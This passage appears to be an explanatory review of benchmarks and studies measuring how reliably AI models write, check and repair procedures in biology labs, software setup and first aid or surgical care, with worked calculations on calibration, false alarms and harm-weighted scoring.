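O'Donoghue and colleagues made protocols easier to score by replacing free text with a choice from a list. GPT-4 translated 100 published protocols, averaging 12.5 steps each, into pseudocode in which each line calls a named function. A scientist checked every line, and 59 of the translations needed no edits. The model under test received a title, a description and the list of functions, and had to rebuild the pseudocode. Any departure from the reference counted as an error, even if the steps were in a different but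 valid order.

The order in which the functions were listed revealed part of the answer. GPT-4 chose the correct next function 70.6% of the time when the functions were in their original order and 57.0% when the list was shuffled. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from about 65% to 36%. These figures are now of historical interest, but any test that lists materials or steps in the order of use can have the same problem.

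BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov released in 2024, tests models on protocols with planted errors. According to *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), each protocol contains one critical mistake, and the model has to find the faulty step. Harmless differences from a reference no longer count against the model, but a model that knows every protocol contains a mistake doesn't have to decide whether to report one.

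In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) changed a reagent, a value or an operation in some published steps, left others alone, and had models judge each step as true or false. GPT-4-turbo found 16% of the errors, and the published scores imply that it flagged about 4% of the sound steps. DeepSeek-R1 found 66% of the errors but flagged about 40% of the sound steps. Their accuracies, 56% and 63%, don't show this difference. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reported an accuracy of 67% for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

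BenchBench-Protocol, also from August 2026, contains 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. Sivakumar and colleagues identified the changes by comparing the published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work. The model receives a scientist's question and the published protocol, can search the web, and writes a free-form answer. Each weighted criterion that the answer fails to meet counts as an error. Many of the criteria concern later steps that a change affects. For example, someone who doubles the number of samples may also need to prepare more buffer, the solution that keeps acidity stable.

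Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores are the share of weighted credit earned, not the chance that the adapted protocol works. An answer could earn most of the credit and still omit the one change that determines whether the experiment works. Claude Opus 5 would score about 75% if someone could always pick the best of ten answers, but a scientist without the criteria can't reliably do that. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not measure how well human experts do on them, so the scores may understate how well the models handle everyday changes.

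Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, tested repair as well as detection. Their October 2026 benchmark has 2,000 altered protocols, 500 for each of four kinds of error:

- a wrong value or reagent, such as incubating at 4°C instead of 37°C
- a missing step that a later step relies on
- an inconsistency between steps, such as preparing one number of samples and later using reagents for another
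- a vague instruction, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 microliters

It also has 259 cases with naturally occurring errors in protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts found and corrected those errors.

The table compares Claude Opus 5 with LabCompiler, a system that uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to diagnose a protocol, repair it and check the repair. This version of LabCompiler had stored lessons from 100 practice cases for each kind of error. "Kind" is the share of cases in which the system named the right kind of error, and "repair" is a score out of 100 from two model judges.

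| Error | Claude Opus 5, kind | Claude Opus 5, repair | LabCompiler, kind | LabCompiler, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9 | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Inconsistent steps | 54.4% | 56.2 | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 25.3 | 64.2% | 35.3 |

The practice cases used the same kinds of alteration as the test, which favors LabCompiler, but the memory also helped with the iGEM errors. It raised the share of those errors named correctly from 54.4% to 76.8% and the repair score from 45.8 to 55.5.

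The low repair scores for vague instructions may partly reflect the scoring. If the instruction is to add "an appropriate amount of buffer", the text may not contain enough information to recover the reference value of 500 microliters. LabCompiler's rule is to leave such gaps for a person to fill, but an unresolved defect scores zero, so a guess that happens to match the reference scores higher than a blank. To measure calibration, the scoring should penalize a wrong guess more than a blank. The benchmark also can't measure false alarms on sound protocols, because every case contains an error.

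### Confidence in protocol details

BioProBench is unusual among these tests because it also scores confidence. In one task, a model chooses from several options to fill a gap in a published protocol, such as a waiting time, and its confidence gets a Brier score. The last column of the table gives the Brier score the model would get if its confidence always equaled its accuracy. The results for the first three models are from the original test, and the others are from Bi and colleagues' test.

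| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 61% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Of the ten models in the original test, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B beat the constant forecast. Liu and colleagues conclude that the more accurate models also had more reliable confidence. Part of that pattern is automatic, because above 50% accuracy, even a constant forecast's Brier score falls as accuracy rises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's confidence contains some information, but it beats the constant forecast only slightly.

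These forecasts concern single details in protocols that people wrote, so they don't show how well a model can predict whether its own protocol will work. Models' confidence may be even less reliable when a scientist sends a picture. In *VIALS* (2026), a test on images from the life sciences, models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when they chose 4 or 5, no model was right more than 30% of the time.

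### How BioPRM checks a protocol

BioPRM, from October 2026, is a process reward model for written biology protocols. Its input is the scientist's request and the complete protocol, in which each step lists an action, the objects involved and the settings. It doesn't see a reference protocol. It returns three kinds of output:

1. an error score between 0 and 1 for each step
2. the likely type of error for each step: a wrong action, object or setting, or a condition that earlier steps haven't met
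3. a separate error score for the whole protocol

The underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the text from beginning to end. The score for a step combines the model's internal state at the end of that step with its state at the end of the protocol, so later steps can affect the score. This matters in cases like the discarded liquid, where the next step reveals the mistake. The whole-protocol score uses only the final state.

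The labels mark the step that contains the error, not every later step it affects. A protocol counts as correct only if every step is correct. An unspecified amount is not an error by itself, so "an appropriate amount of buffer" could pass here but counts as a defect in LabCompiler's benchmark. Therefore, 90% confidence that a protocol is correct means something different in each test.

Language models made the altered protocols and proposed the labels. Two people with biological expertise reviewed each protocol that the researchers had collected themselves, but nobody did a further manual review of the protocols taken from SciRecipe, an existing dataset.

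Training has two stages. In the first, BioPRM learns to predict all three kinds of label. The second adds 10,586 matched pairs, each consisting of a correct protocol and a copy with one field changed in one step. Let $d$ be the logit of the error score for that step. The additional loss is

$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(d_{\text{altered}}-d_{\text{correct}})}\bigr)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two versions get the same score, 0.13 when the altered step's logit is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Because the pairs are otherwise identical, BioPRM can't reduce this loss by learning that some topics or writing styles contain errors more often. But adding the same amount to both logits leaves the loss unchanged, so this loss trains ranking but not calibration. The second stage also keeps the original training losses, which depend on the level of the scores.

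The second stage raised the F1 score for steps only slightly, from 76.4 to 76.9. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that BioPRM flags). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Detection without calibration

The test set has 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, or about 4.4 steps per protocol. About 11% of the steps contain an error. BioPRM found 70.3% of these errors, and 85.0% of the steps it flagged did contain errors. Its AUROC for steps was 0.945. It found 79.6% of the faulty protocols, and its AUROC for whole protocols was 0.915.

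BioPRM did worse on steps that depend on earlier conditions, where it caught and correctly labeled only 49% of errors. The test favors BioPRM over general models because BioPRM was trained on errors made in the same way as the test errors. The paper leaves longer protocols and natural errors to future work.

*BioPRM* reports only detection and ranking scores, with no ECE or Brier score. An error score of 0.8 therefore can't be read as an 80% chance of an error. The thresholds suggest that the scores are too high. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on a separate set of protocols, which were 0.76 for steps and 0.71 for whole protocols. F1 can be written as

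$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{errors found}}{\text{cases flagged}+\text{all errors}}$$

Flagging one more case with error probability p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever p is greater than F1/2. Since F1 is at most 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5. Thresholds of 0.76 and 0.71 therefore suggest that steps with scores a little above 0.5 are wrong less than half the time. This is only weak evidence because chance can shift the best threshold, so a tester would need to compare the scores directly with the share of errors.

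### False alarms in a 20-step protocol

As with the judges described earlier, small false-alarm rates per step add up over a whole protocol. If each of n sound steps has an independent probability α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

BioPRM's false-alarm rate is 1.61% per step, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 steps is 1 − 0.9839²⁰, or about 28%. GPT-6-luna, a general OpenAI model that judged the same protocols, has a rate of 8.37% per step, which raises that chance to about 83%. The table shows how widely the general models differ.

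| Checker | Wrong steps found | Sound steps flagged | Sound 20-step protocols flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 42% |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 83% |
| Claude-sonnet-5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 89% |

These rates determine how much a flag should worry the reader. Suppose one in ten 20-step protocols has exactly one faulty step and the rest have none. BioPRM would flag at least one step in 78% of the faulty protocols and 28% of the sound ones, so a flagged protocol would be faulty about 24% of the time. GPT-6-luna would flag at least one step in 92% of the faulty protocols and 83% of the sound ones, so a flagged protocol would be faulty 11% of the time, barely more than the 10% before the check.

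The calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, because BioPRM's inputs have at most seven steps. False alarms may also cluster, for instance when an unusual but valid method makes several steps look wrong. As with step failures, dependence between false alarms could lower the 28% to as little as 1.6% or raise it to at most 32%.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. Keeping the chance of a false alarm to 5% over 20 independent steps would require a rate of 0.26% per step, about a sixth of BioPRM's. Another option is to use only a score for the whole protocol, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. On the short test protocols, BioPRM's whole-protocol score wrongly flagged 9.4% of the sound ones. GPT-6-luna wrongly flagged 42.8% when asked about the whole protocol, more than the roughly 32% that its step rate implies for protocols of average length.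 The test doesn't show how these rates change with length.

### A trial with 153 novices

Tests of text can't show whether people get further in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The trial covered laboratory skills that have legitimate uses but could also be misused.

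The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use the internet without language models. Both groups received goals but no protocols, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the trial tested advice given during the work rather than a protocol written in advance.

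The main outcome was whether participants completed a core workflow of three tasks. In the model group, 4 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more completion in the model group would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the model group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible both with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

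The model group's results looked better on individual steps. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed each step except the final step of one task. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist through the later steps even if models give no further help. The same people also attempted several tasks. Using a statistical model that treats the steps of a task as a sequence, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that model access helped, depending on the task.

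A model can help people get further through a protocol without measurably changing how many complete it. Suppose 75% of the model group and 60% of the internet group reach the last stage, and 10% of those who reach it succeed in each group. Completion is then 7.5% and 6%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. A trial would need roughly 4,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI agents, which often completed 60% to 70% of the required steps in a scientific task but still failed the whole task.

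People also overestimated how many participants would complete the whole workflow. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete it. The researchers had planned for even higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%, so they considered about 75 people per group enough. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

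Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that model access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Model access most likely gives a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit and some harm.

The outcomes don't separate bad advice from mistakes in following good advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to show than to write. The trial used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added on day 28, so it can't show how much current models would help or whether people who are better at using them would finish more often.

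## Software installation and setup

Testers can repeat a software setup far more easily than a laboratory protocol. They usually run it in a container, an isolated software environment that starts from the same state every time. The goal is typically to get a project working from its repository, the folder that holds its code, settings and documentation. In the tests by Eliseeva and colleagues, the most expensive agent cost an average of only $0.25 per project in model fees.

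Most results in this field concern AI agents, not instructions for people. But many of the agents produce a script or a Dockerfile (a list of commands that builds a container). When a tester runs that file on a fresh machine without the agent, the process resembles a person following a written guide without making mistakes or improvising.

### One setup, from the repository to the tests

Eliseeva and colleagues describe the setup of tablib, a Python library for tables of data. Its README, the file that introduces a project, has no installation instructions. A settings file says that tablib needs Python 3.9 or later and lists optional packages for different file formats. GPT-4o-mini attempted the setup in three ways:

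- As an agent, it read the settings file, chose a suitable Python version and installed all the optional packages.
- In a single reply, it chose a suitable Python version but left out the optional packages. The script finished without an error.
- In a method that searches the documentation and then writes a script, it chose Python 3.8 and the wrong installer. The script stopped with an error.

Other projects also need system libraries, files in particular places, or a running database. A fault in any of these can go unnoticed for several steps.

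| Fault | Where it enters | When it becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Python version | Choosing the version | When the installer rejects it, or later as odd behavior |
| Missing system library | Preparing the machine | When a program first needs the library |
| Wrong file path | Writing a command or setting | When a command or test opens the file |
| Missing optional package | Installing packages | When someone uses the feature |
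| Database not running | Starting services | When the tests run |

One fault can also hide another. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical chain in which installing a package reveals a missing compiler, and adding the compiler reveals a missing system library. Once the library is installed, the test program can load and list the tests, a stage called collection. It might not become clear until then that the tests need a service that isn't running.

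### What counts as a working setup

The loosest common definition of success is an exit code of zero, which means the script ended without reporting an error. Stricter definitions require that the project builds, that its tests run, or that its functions work. Eliseeva and colleagues used a program to check Python projects for missing imports, which are packages the code uses but the setup didn't install, and they checked whether Java and Kotlin projects build.

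Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SetupX*, use two model agents to judge a setup. One looks for faults by importing packages, trying documented commands and running the tests, and the other checks each accusation. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026), in *EnvAgent*, wrote 2,108 checks for 54 projects, covering files, settings and commands that should work. (Their test set is also called EnvBench, but it is not the one by Eliseeva and colleagues.)

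The table shows how far the result for the same setups can fall under a stricter definition.

| Agent and model | Looser definition | Result | Stricter definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliseeva and colleagues' agent, GPT-4o, Python | Exit code of zero | 94% | No missing imports | 7% |
| Same agent, Java and Kotlin | Exit code of zero | 82% | Project builds | 29% |
| EnvBench agent, Qwen3.5-plus | Import check | 90% | No fault upheld by the judge | 38% |
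| EnvAgent, Claude Opus 4 | Container builds and runs | 91% | Weighted checks passed | 74% |
| Graph2Env, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tests can be collected | 81% | Tests pass | 59% |

In the last two rows, the stricter result is an average share of checks or tests, not a share of projects. Graph2Env is the agent that Pan and colleagues built. In the setups it completed, 56% of failing tests had an error that usually means a service such as a database isn't running.

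Chen and colleagues chose an intermediate definition of success, counting a setup as working if the tests run to the end, even if some fail, because a failed test may be due to a bug in the project. EnvPilot, using DeepSeek-V3, had a 75% success rate under this definition. A model judging runs by the same rule agreed with human experts on 98% of 460 runs.

A strict definition can also reject good setups. When two experienced developers wrote setup scripts for 30 Python projects, every script finished without an error, but only 20 passed Eliseeva and colleagues' import check. Some projects contained obsolete imports, and the checker couldn't follow imports that the code resolves only at runtime.

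Whether a model looks calibrated can depend on how success is defined. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of success to each of the 100 projects that Zhou and colleagues tested. It would be perfectly calibrated if success meant passing the import check, but overconfident by 52 percentage points under the stricter verdict. A correction fitted to the import-check labels would leave the 90% unchanged. Labels from another field are a poor substitute for the stricter ones, since calibration fitted on math carried over badly to code.

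These tools report success or failure, not a probability, and someone who reads "success" as near certainty will often be wrong. If 90 of 100 setups pass the tool's own check but only 38 of the 100 are sound, at most 42% of its reports of success are correct.

Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues report that their agent, SetupX, succeeded on 92% of projects, but Pan and colleagues could collect tests in only 52.5% of its setups. The two papers define success differently, but that explains only part of the gap, because Pan and colleagues also used a different model, chose projects that needed more than a few steps, and rebuilt every setup from scratch.

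### Finding an error and fixing it

An overall success rate doesn't show where a setup went wrong. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores each stage of setup separately. The researchers started with working READMEs from 323 repositories and had Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant two errors in each copy. The errors were of six types: dependencies, commands, file paths, step order, versions, and other.

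GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a setup script from each faulty README. If the script worked anyway, the researchers discarded the error. They used a weak model because a stronger one might have corrected the mistake. After further checks by a model and by people, they split and combined the errors to make 4,201 READMEs with 9,471 errors, or about 2.3 per README.

The system under test has to name each type of error, describe the error, suggest a fix and write a script. GPT-4.1-mini judges the descriptions and fixes, and the script has to build the project and pass a test run. The table shows scores, in percent, for seven of the 20 combinations of method and model. OpenHands is a general coding agent, and Repo2Run is an agent made for setup.

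| Method and model | Planted types named | Named types that were right | Right description | Right fix | Working setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply, GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 33.4 | 39.6 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| Single reply, Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.6 | 37.1 | 45.1 | 28.5 | 3.1 |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.5 | 48.0 | 54.2 | 36.1 | 10.6 |
| Repo2Run, GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 44.2 | 48.5 | 38.6 | 14.1 |
| Repo2Run, DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2 | 46.3 | 44.6 | 41.2 | 16.2 |
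| Repo2Run, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 45.6 | 17.8 |
| Repo2Run, Claude 4 Sonnet | 77.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 22.9 |

Finding an error often did not lead to fixing it. With OpenHands, Claude described 54% of the errors correctly but suggested the right fix for only 36%. With Repo2Run, which restores the container after a failed command, the drop was only 5 percentage points. High detection rates also came with many false alarms. In a single reply, GPT-4.1 named 91% of the planted error types, but two thirds of the types it named were wrong. No combination of model and setup was right more than half the time when it named an error type.

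Kuang and colleagues treat the further drop from correct fixes to working setups as a sign that agents struggle to act on their own diagnosis. They describe agents that suggested the right command but left it out of the final script, or that introduced new faults. But a setup works only if the agent fixes every error in the README. If each fix independently has a 47.3% chance of success, agents would fully repair a README with the average number of errors about 19% of the time, close to the 22.9% observed. Most of the drop could therefore come from having several errors to fix.

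All four models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Who can use an error message

Installation software often reports what went wrong. In one case that Chen and colleagues recorded, the build tool for the programming language Rust stopped because the file libgcc_s.so.1 was missing. A single command to install the libgcc package fixed the problem. An agent or an experienced Linux user can often work this out from the message, but a beginner may not recognize the file name.

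Eventual success therefore depends on the reader as well as on the text. Let p be the chance that a step works at the first attempt, v the chance that a failure produces a visible message, and k the chance that the reader can fix the fault from that message. If the reader fixes each fault before moving on, the chance of getting past a step is

$$p+(1-p)\,v\,k$$

This is a simpler version of the earlier recovery model. In the same 20-step guide, with p = 97%, there is a 54% chance that every step works at the first attempt. If 80% of faults are visible (v = 80%), a skilled reader who fixes 90% of those finishes 84% of the time, while a novice who fixes 10% finishes 57% of the time. A forecast of 54% is therefore about right for the novice but 30 points too low for the skilled reader.

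The values of v and k are invented, and we can't estimate them from these benchmarks because no people follow the instructions in them. Eliseeva and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which beginners reproducing language research found setup the hardest part.

Results from agents support the idea that experience helps. Giving an agent a store of fixes from other projects raised success from 82% to 92% for SetupX and from 62.5% to 75% for EnvPilot. Agents also needed feedback in Chen and colleagues' tests, where a method that wrote the whole script without seeing any output succeeded on none of the projects.

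A repair can go wrong even with an error message. Agents sometimes repeat the same failing command, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a fix may appear to work but cause a conflict several steps later. SetupX saves copies of the container so it can return to an earlier state, but someone installing software on their own laptop often has no such copy.

An agent can repair an environment and still write an incorrect guide. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopped once it could collect the tests in the container it had been changing, and left a Dockerfile. Pan and colleagues rebuilt each setup from that file, and 22 of Claude Code's 57 failures occurred because the container didn't build. Graph2Env replays its own instructions in a fresh container before it stops, and only one of its 38 failures was a build failure. Anyone who turns an agent's run into a guide should also replay the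 instructions in a fresh container.

### Errors without a message

Users can't recover from a fault if nothing signals it. Cheng and colleagues point out that a missing optional package can make a test program skip tests without reporting a failure. The tablib script that left out optional packages also finished normally, so a user might not notice the omission until a file failed to open.

Package names are another source of silent errors. Python code with the line "import docx" needs the package python-docx. In an example from Pan and colleagues, Repo2Run installed docx instead. That package exists, so the install command can succeed.

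Models also invent package names. If nobody has registered the name, the install command fails with an error. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the public collections of Python and JavaScript packages. If an attacker does so, the same command installs the attacker's code without an error. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

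*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models name packages that don't exist, using 199,840 answers to programming questions. The share of package names that didn't exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. These figures, from November 2026, replace higher ones in earlier versions of the paper. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the large gap between the two groups has closed, but the best models have barely improved.

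All five models invented the same 104 package names, so asking a second model to confirm a name won't always catch the error. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously been used for malware that the registries removed.

As with setup success, the measured rate of invented packages depends on the definition. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% on Python across eight models, including very small ones. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Letting the models look up information before answering reduced the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

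*Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package name as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, because the model couldn't have learned of it.

Comparing the package name in an install command with the one in the project's own documentation is safer than only checking that the name exists. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The models invented package names up to 10% of the time on routine programming requests, compared with 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke the error.

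## Medical and care procedures

Care procedures often allow no second attempt, unlike work in a software container, which can be restarted from a clean copy. A caregiver can't take back food given to an unconscious person or undo a careless movement of an injured spine. Errors range from harmless to potentially fatal, and a correct action can become dangerous if it comes too early or too late.

Much of the medical evidence concerns clinical reasoning, such as working out a diagnosis or risk score, and less concerns instructions that a patient or bystander carries out.

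### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Consider two ten-step first-aid guides for severe bleeding. In both, eight steps are always right. The other two are to write on the skin the time when the tourniquet went on, and to leave the tourniquet in place until help arrives. An error in the first does 1 unit of harm and an error in the second does 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|
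| Chance of an error in writing the time | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of an error in leaving the tourniquet on | 1% | 10% |
| Average step accuracy | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Chance of no error, if steps are independent | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Expected harm | 1.1 | 10.0 |

If step t has error probability $e_t$ and an error there does harm $h_t$, the expected harm is the sum of $e_t h_t$ over all steps. This holds even if the errors depend on each other, as long as the harms add up. Guide B's expected harm is nine times that of the other guide, but average accuracy doesn't reflect the difference. If the step confidences were perfectly calibrated, the expected Brier score would also be the same for both guides.

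A tester can bring harm into the score by weighting each step:

$$B_{\text{harm}}=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,(c_t-y_t)^2}{\sum_t h_t}$$

Here $c_t$ is the confidence in step t and $y_t$ is 1 if the step is right. The score remains strictly proper if the weights are positive and the tester fixes them in advance. If a model states 99% confidence in each of the two uncertain steps, the ordinary Brier score for those steps is 0.054 on average for either guide, but the weighted score is 0.011 for guide A and 0.097 for guide B.

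Harm also determines how much confidence is enough to skip a check. If a check always catches the error and its burden equals k units of harm, it is worth making whenever confidence is below 1 − k/h, where h is the harm from the error. With k = 0.5, the threshold is 50% for writing the time and 99.5% for leaving the tourniquet on. For the most dangerous steps, calibration therefore matters most near the top of the confidence scale, where testing it takes very many attempts.

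Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) use a cruder form of harm weighting in *HandsOnAid*. They trained Gemma 2B, which is small enough to run offline on a phone, to answer first-aid questions. Four larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored its answers to 41 questions on a scale from 0 to 5. An answer containing any of twelve dangerous instructions, such as removing a tourniquet, scores 0 or 1 however good the rest is.

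The best version, which also looked up a similar example from its training data, averaged 2.51. Without the lookup the average was 2.34, and the difference could be due to chance. The share of scores of 0 or 1 fell more sharply, from 25.0% to 13.4%. But at least one judge flagged a dangerous instruction in 8 of the 41 answers, compared with 9 before. The judges rated only the text, and nobody carried out the advice.

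Whether a step counts as dangerous also depends on the guideline. The twelve instructions include abdominal thrusts for choking because the Australian and New Zealand guideline calls for back blows and chest thrusts. British and American guidelines recommend abdominal thrusts for adults, so the same step could be right in one country and a severe error in another.

### Every step present, in an unsafe order

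In a gastric bypass, the surgeon joins the stomach to the small bowel and then tests the join for leaks. The team clamps the bowel below the join, injects dye and looks for any that escapes. If they inject the dye before clamping, it runs down the bowel and the test is worthless. In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT a plan with the steps in this wrong order, and it approved the plan because every required step was there.

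Two experienced surgeons turned an existing protocol into rules for which steps are required, which are allowed, and which must come before others in each phase of the operation. The researchers then assembled 191 sequences that follow the rules, including many that differ from the standard order, and 199 that break them. The published percentages imply that 71 of the invalid sequences had errors only in order, 68 only in content, and 60 in both.

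The table shows the percentage of sequences that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Valid | Order errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 18.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Relative order | 93.2 | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5 | 11.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4 | 18.3 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 38.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 80.3 | 97.1 |

Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn a plan into the standard sequence, so it rejected most valid alternatives. The relative-order measure compares the order of pairs of steps. It accepted most plans of every kind, because one misplaced step changes few pairs and the measure ignores repeated steps. The model judges were good at spotting wrong content, but all except Claude missed most order errors, and Claude rejected 38% of the valid plans.

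The judges' instructions probably explain part of this result. The prompt listed the required and allowed steps but left out the ordering rules, because including them would have given away the answers. Judges were also supposed to reject a plan for its order only if that order made the goal of the phase impossible. Some of the surgeons' rules are stricter, such as the rule that the team may rinse the area only after clamping has begun. A judge that accepted earlier rinsing would have followed its prompt but lost a point. The dye example, however, is a failure even by the prompt's standard.

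Labels from such a judge would hide overconfidence. If 80 of 100 plans are sound and the other 20 have only order errors, GPT-5.2 would pass about 94 of the 100.

Li and colleagues also had models plan the rest of an operation from video. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B was given the current step, 48.6% of its plans for finishing the phase satisfied the rules. Adding a list of each phase's steps raised this to 73.0%, but adding descriptions of the steps lowered it slightly, to 44.8%.

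### Advice during wound care

Giving someone the procedure can also cause a new kind of error when they are partway through it. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients with an average age of 72.5. While waiting for surgeons to close their wounds, the patients practiced a 14-step dressing routine on a mock facial wound. They wore a smartwatch and spoke to a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Fifty-seven of them asked 171 questions in total.

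Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 (41.9%) couldn't be answered from the written procedure alone. One patient asked, "Is this the tape?" A model can have full confidence that the step requires tape but no basis for confidence that the patient is holding it. It therefore needs one confidence figure for the instructions and another for the patient's situation.

The researchers later gave the questions, with the conversation so far, to seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sorted the errors into five types:

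- **Wrong:** the advice is incorrect, such as insisting that one side of the dressing must face the wound when either side will do.
- **Visual:** the model confirms something it can't see, such as that the patient is holding the Vaseline.
- **Premature:** the model introduces a later step before anything shows that the current one is complete.
- **Unanswered:** the reply doesn't address the question.
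- **Ignored:** the model treats a known fact as unknown, such as asking a patient who has just cleaned the counter to make sure it is clean.

On average, 68% of replies contained at least one error. The share fell to 63% when the models also received the full 14-step procedure, and to 55% when they received a clinical handout as well. But the procedure made six of the seven models (all but Claude 3.5 Haiku) more likely to move the patient on too early. A manual review found 35 replies that newly introduced a later step and only 7 that no longer did. Bali and colleagues explain that the models could see from the procedure which step came next, but not whether the patient had finished the current one.

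This is a net increase of 28 among 1,197 replies, or about 2 percentage points, while the overall error rate fell by 5 points. The count also doesn't measure harm. In one example, GPT-4o told a patient washing their hands that they could go on to the next step once their hands were clean. That poses little danger, and a printed guide shows the next step anyway. Moving on early would matter more in a procedure where the next step depends on finishing the current one, as with the clamp and the dye.

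Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. The researchers told six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, not to assume facts they couldn't see or move on before the current step was complete. The average error rate was still 47.5%, and even the best combination of model and context had errors in 28.1% of replies. GPT-4o did most of the labeling, and the researchers checked its labels against human labels only on whether a reply contained any error. Patients never received the replies, so it is unknown how many of these errors would have led to a mistake in the dressing.

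### Checking the steps of a medical calculation

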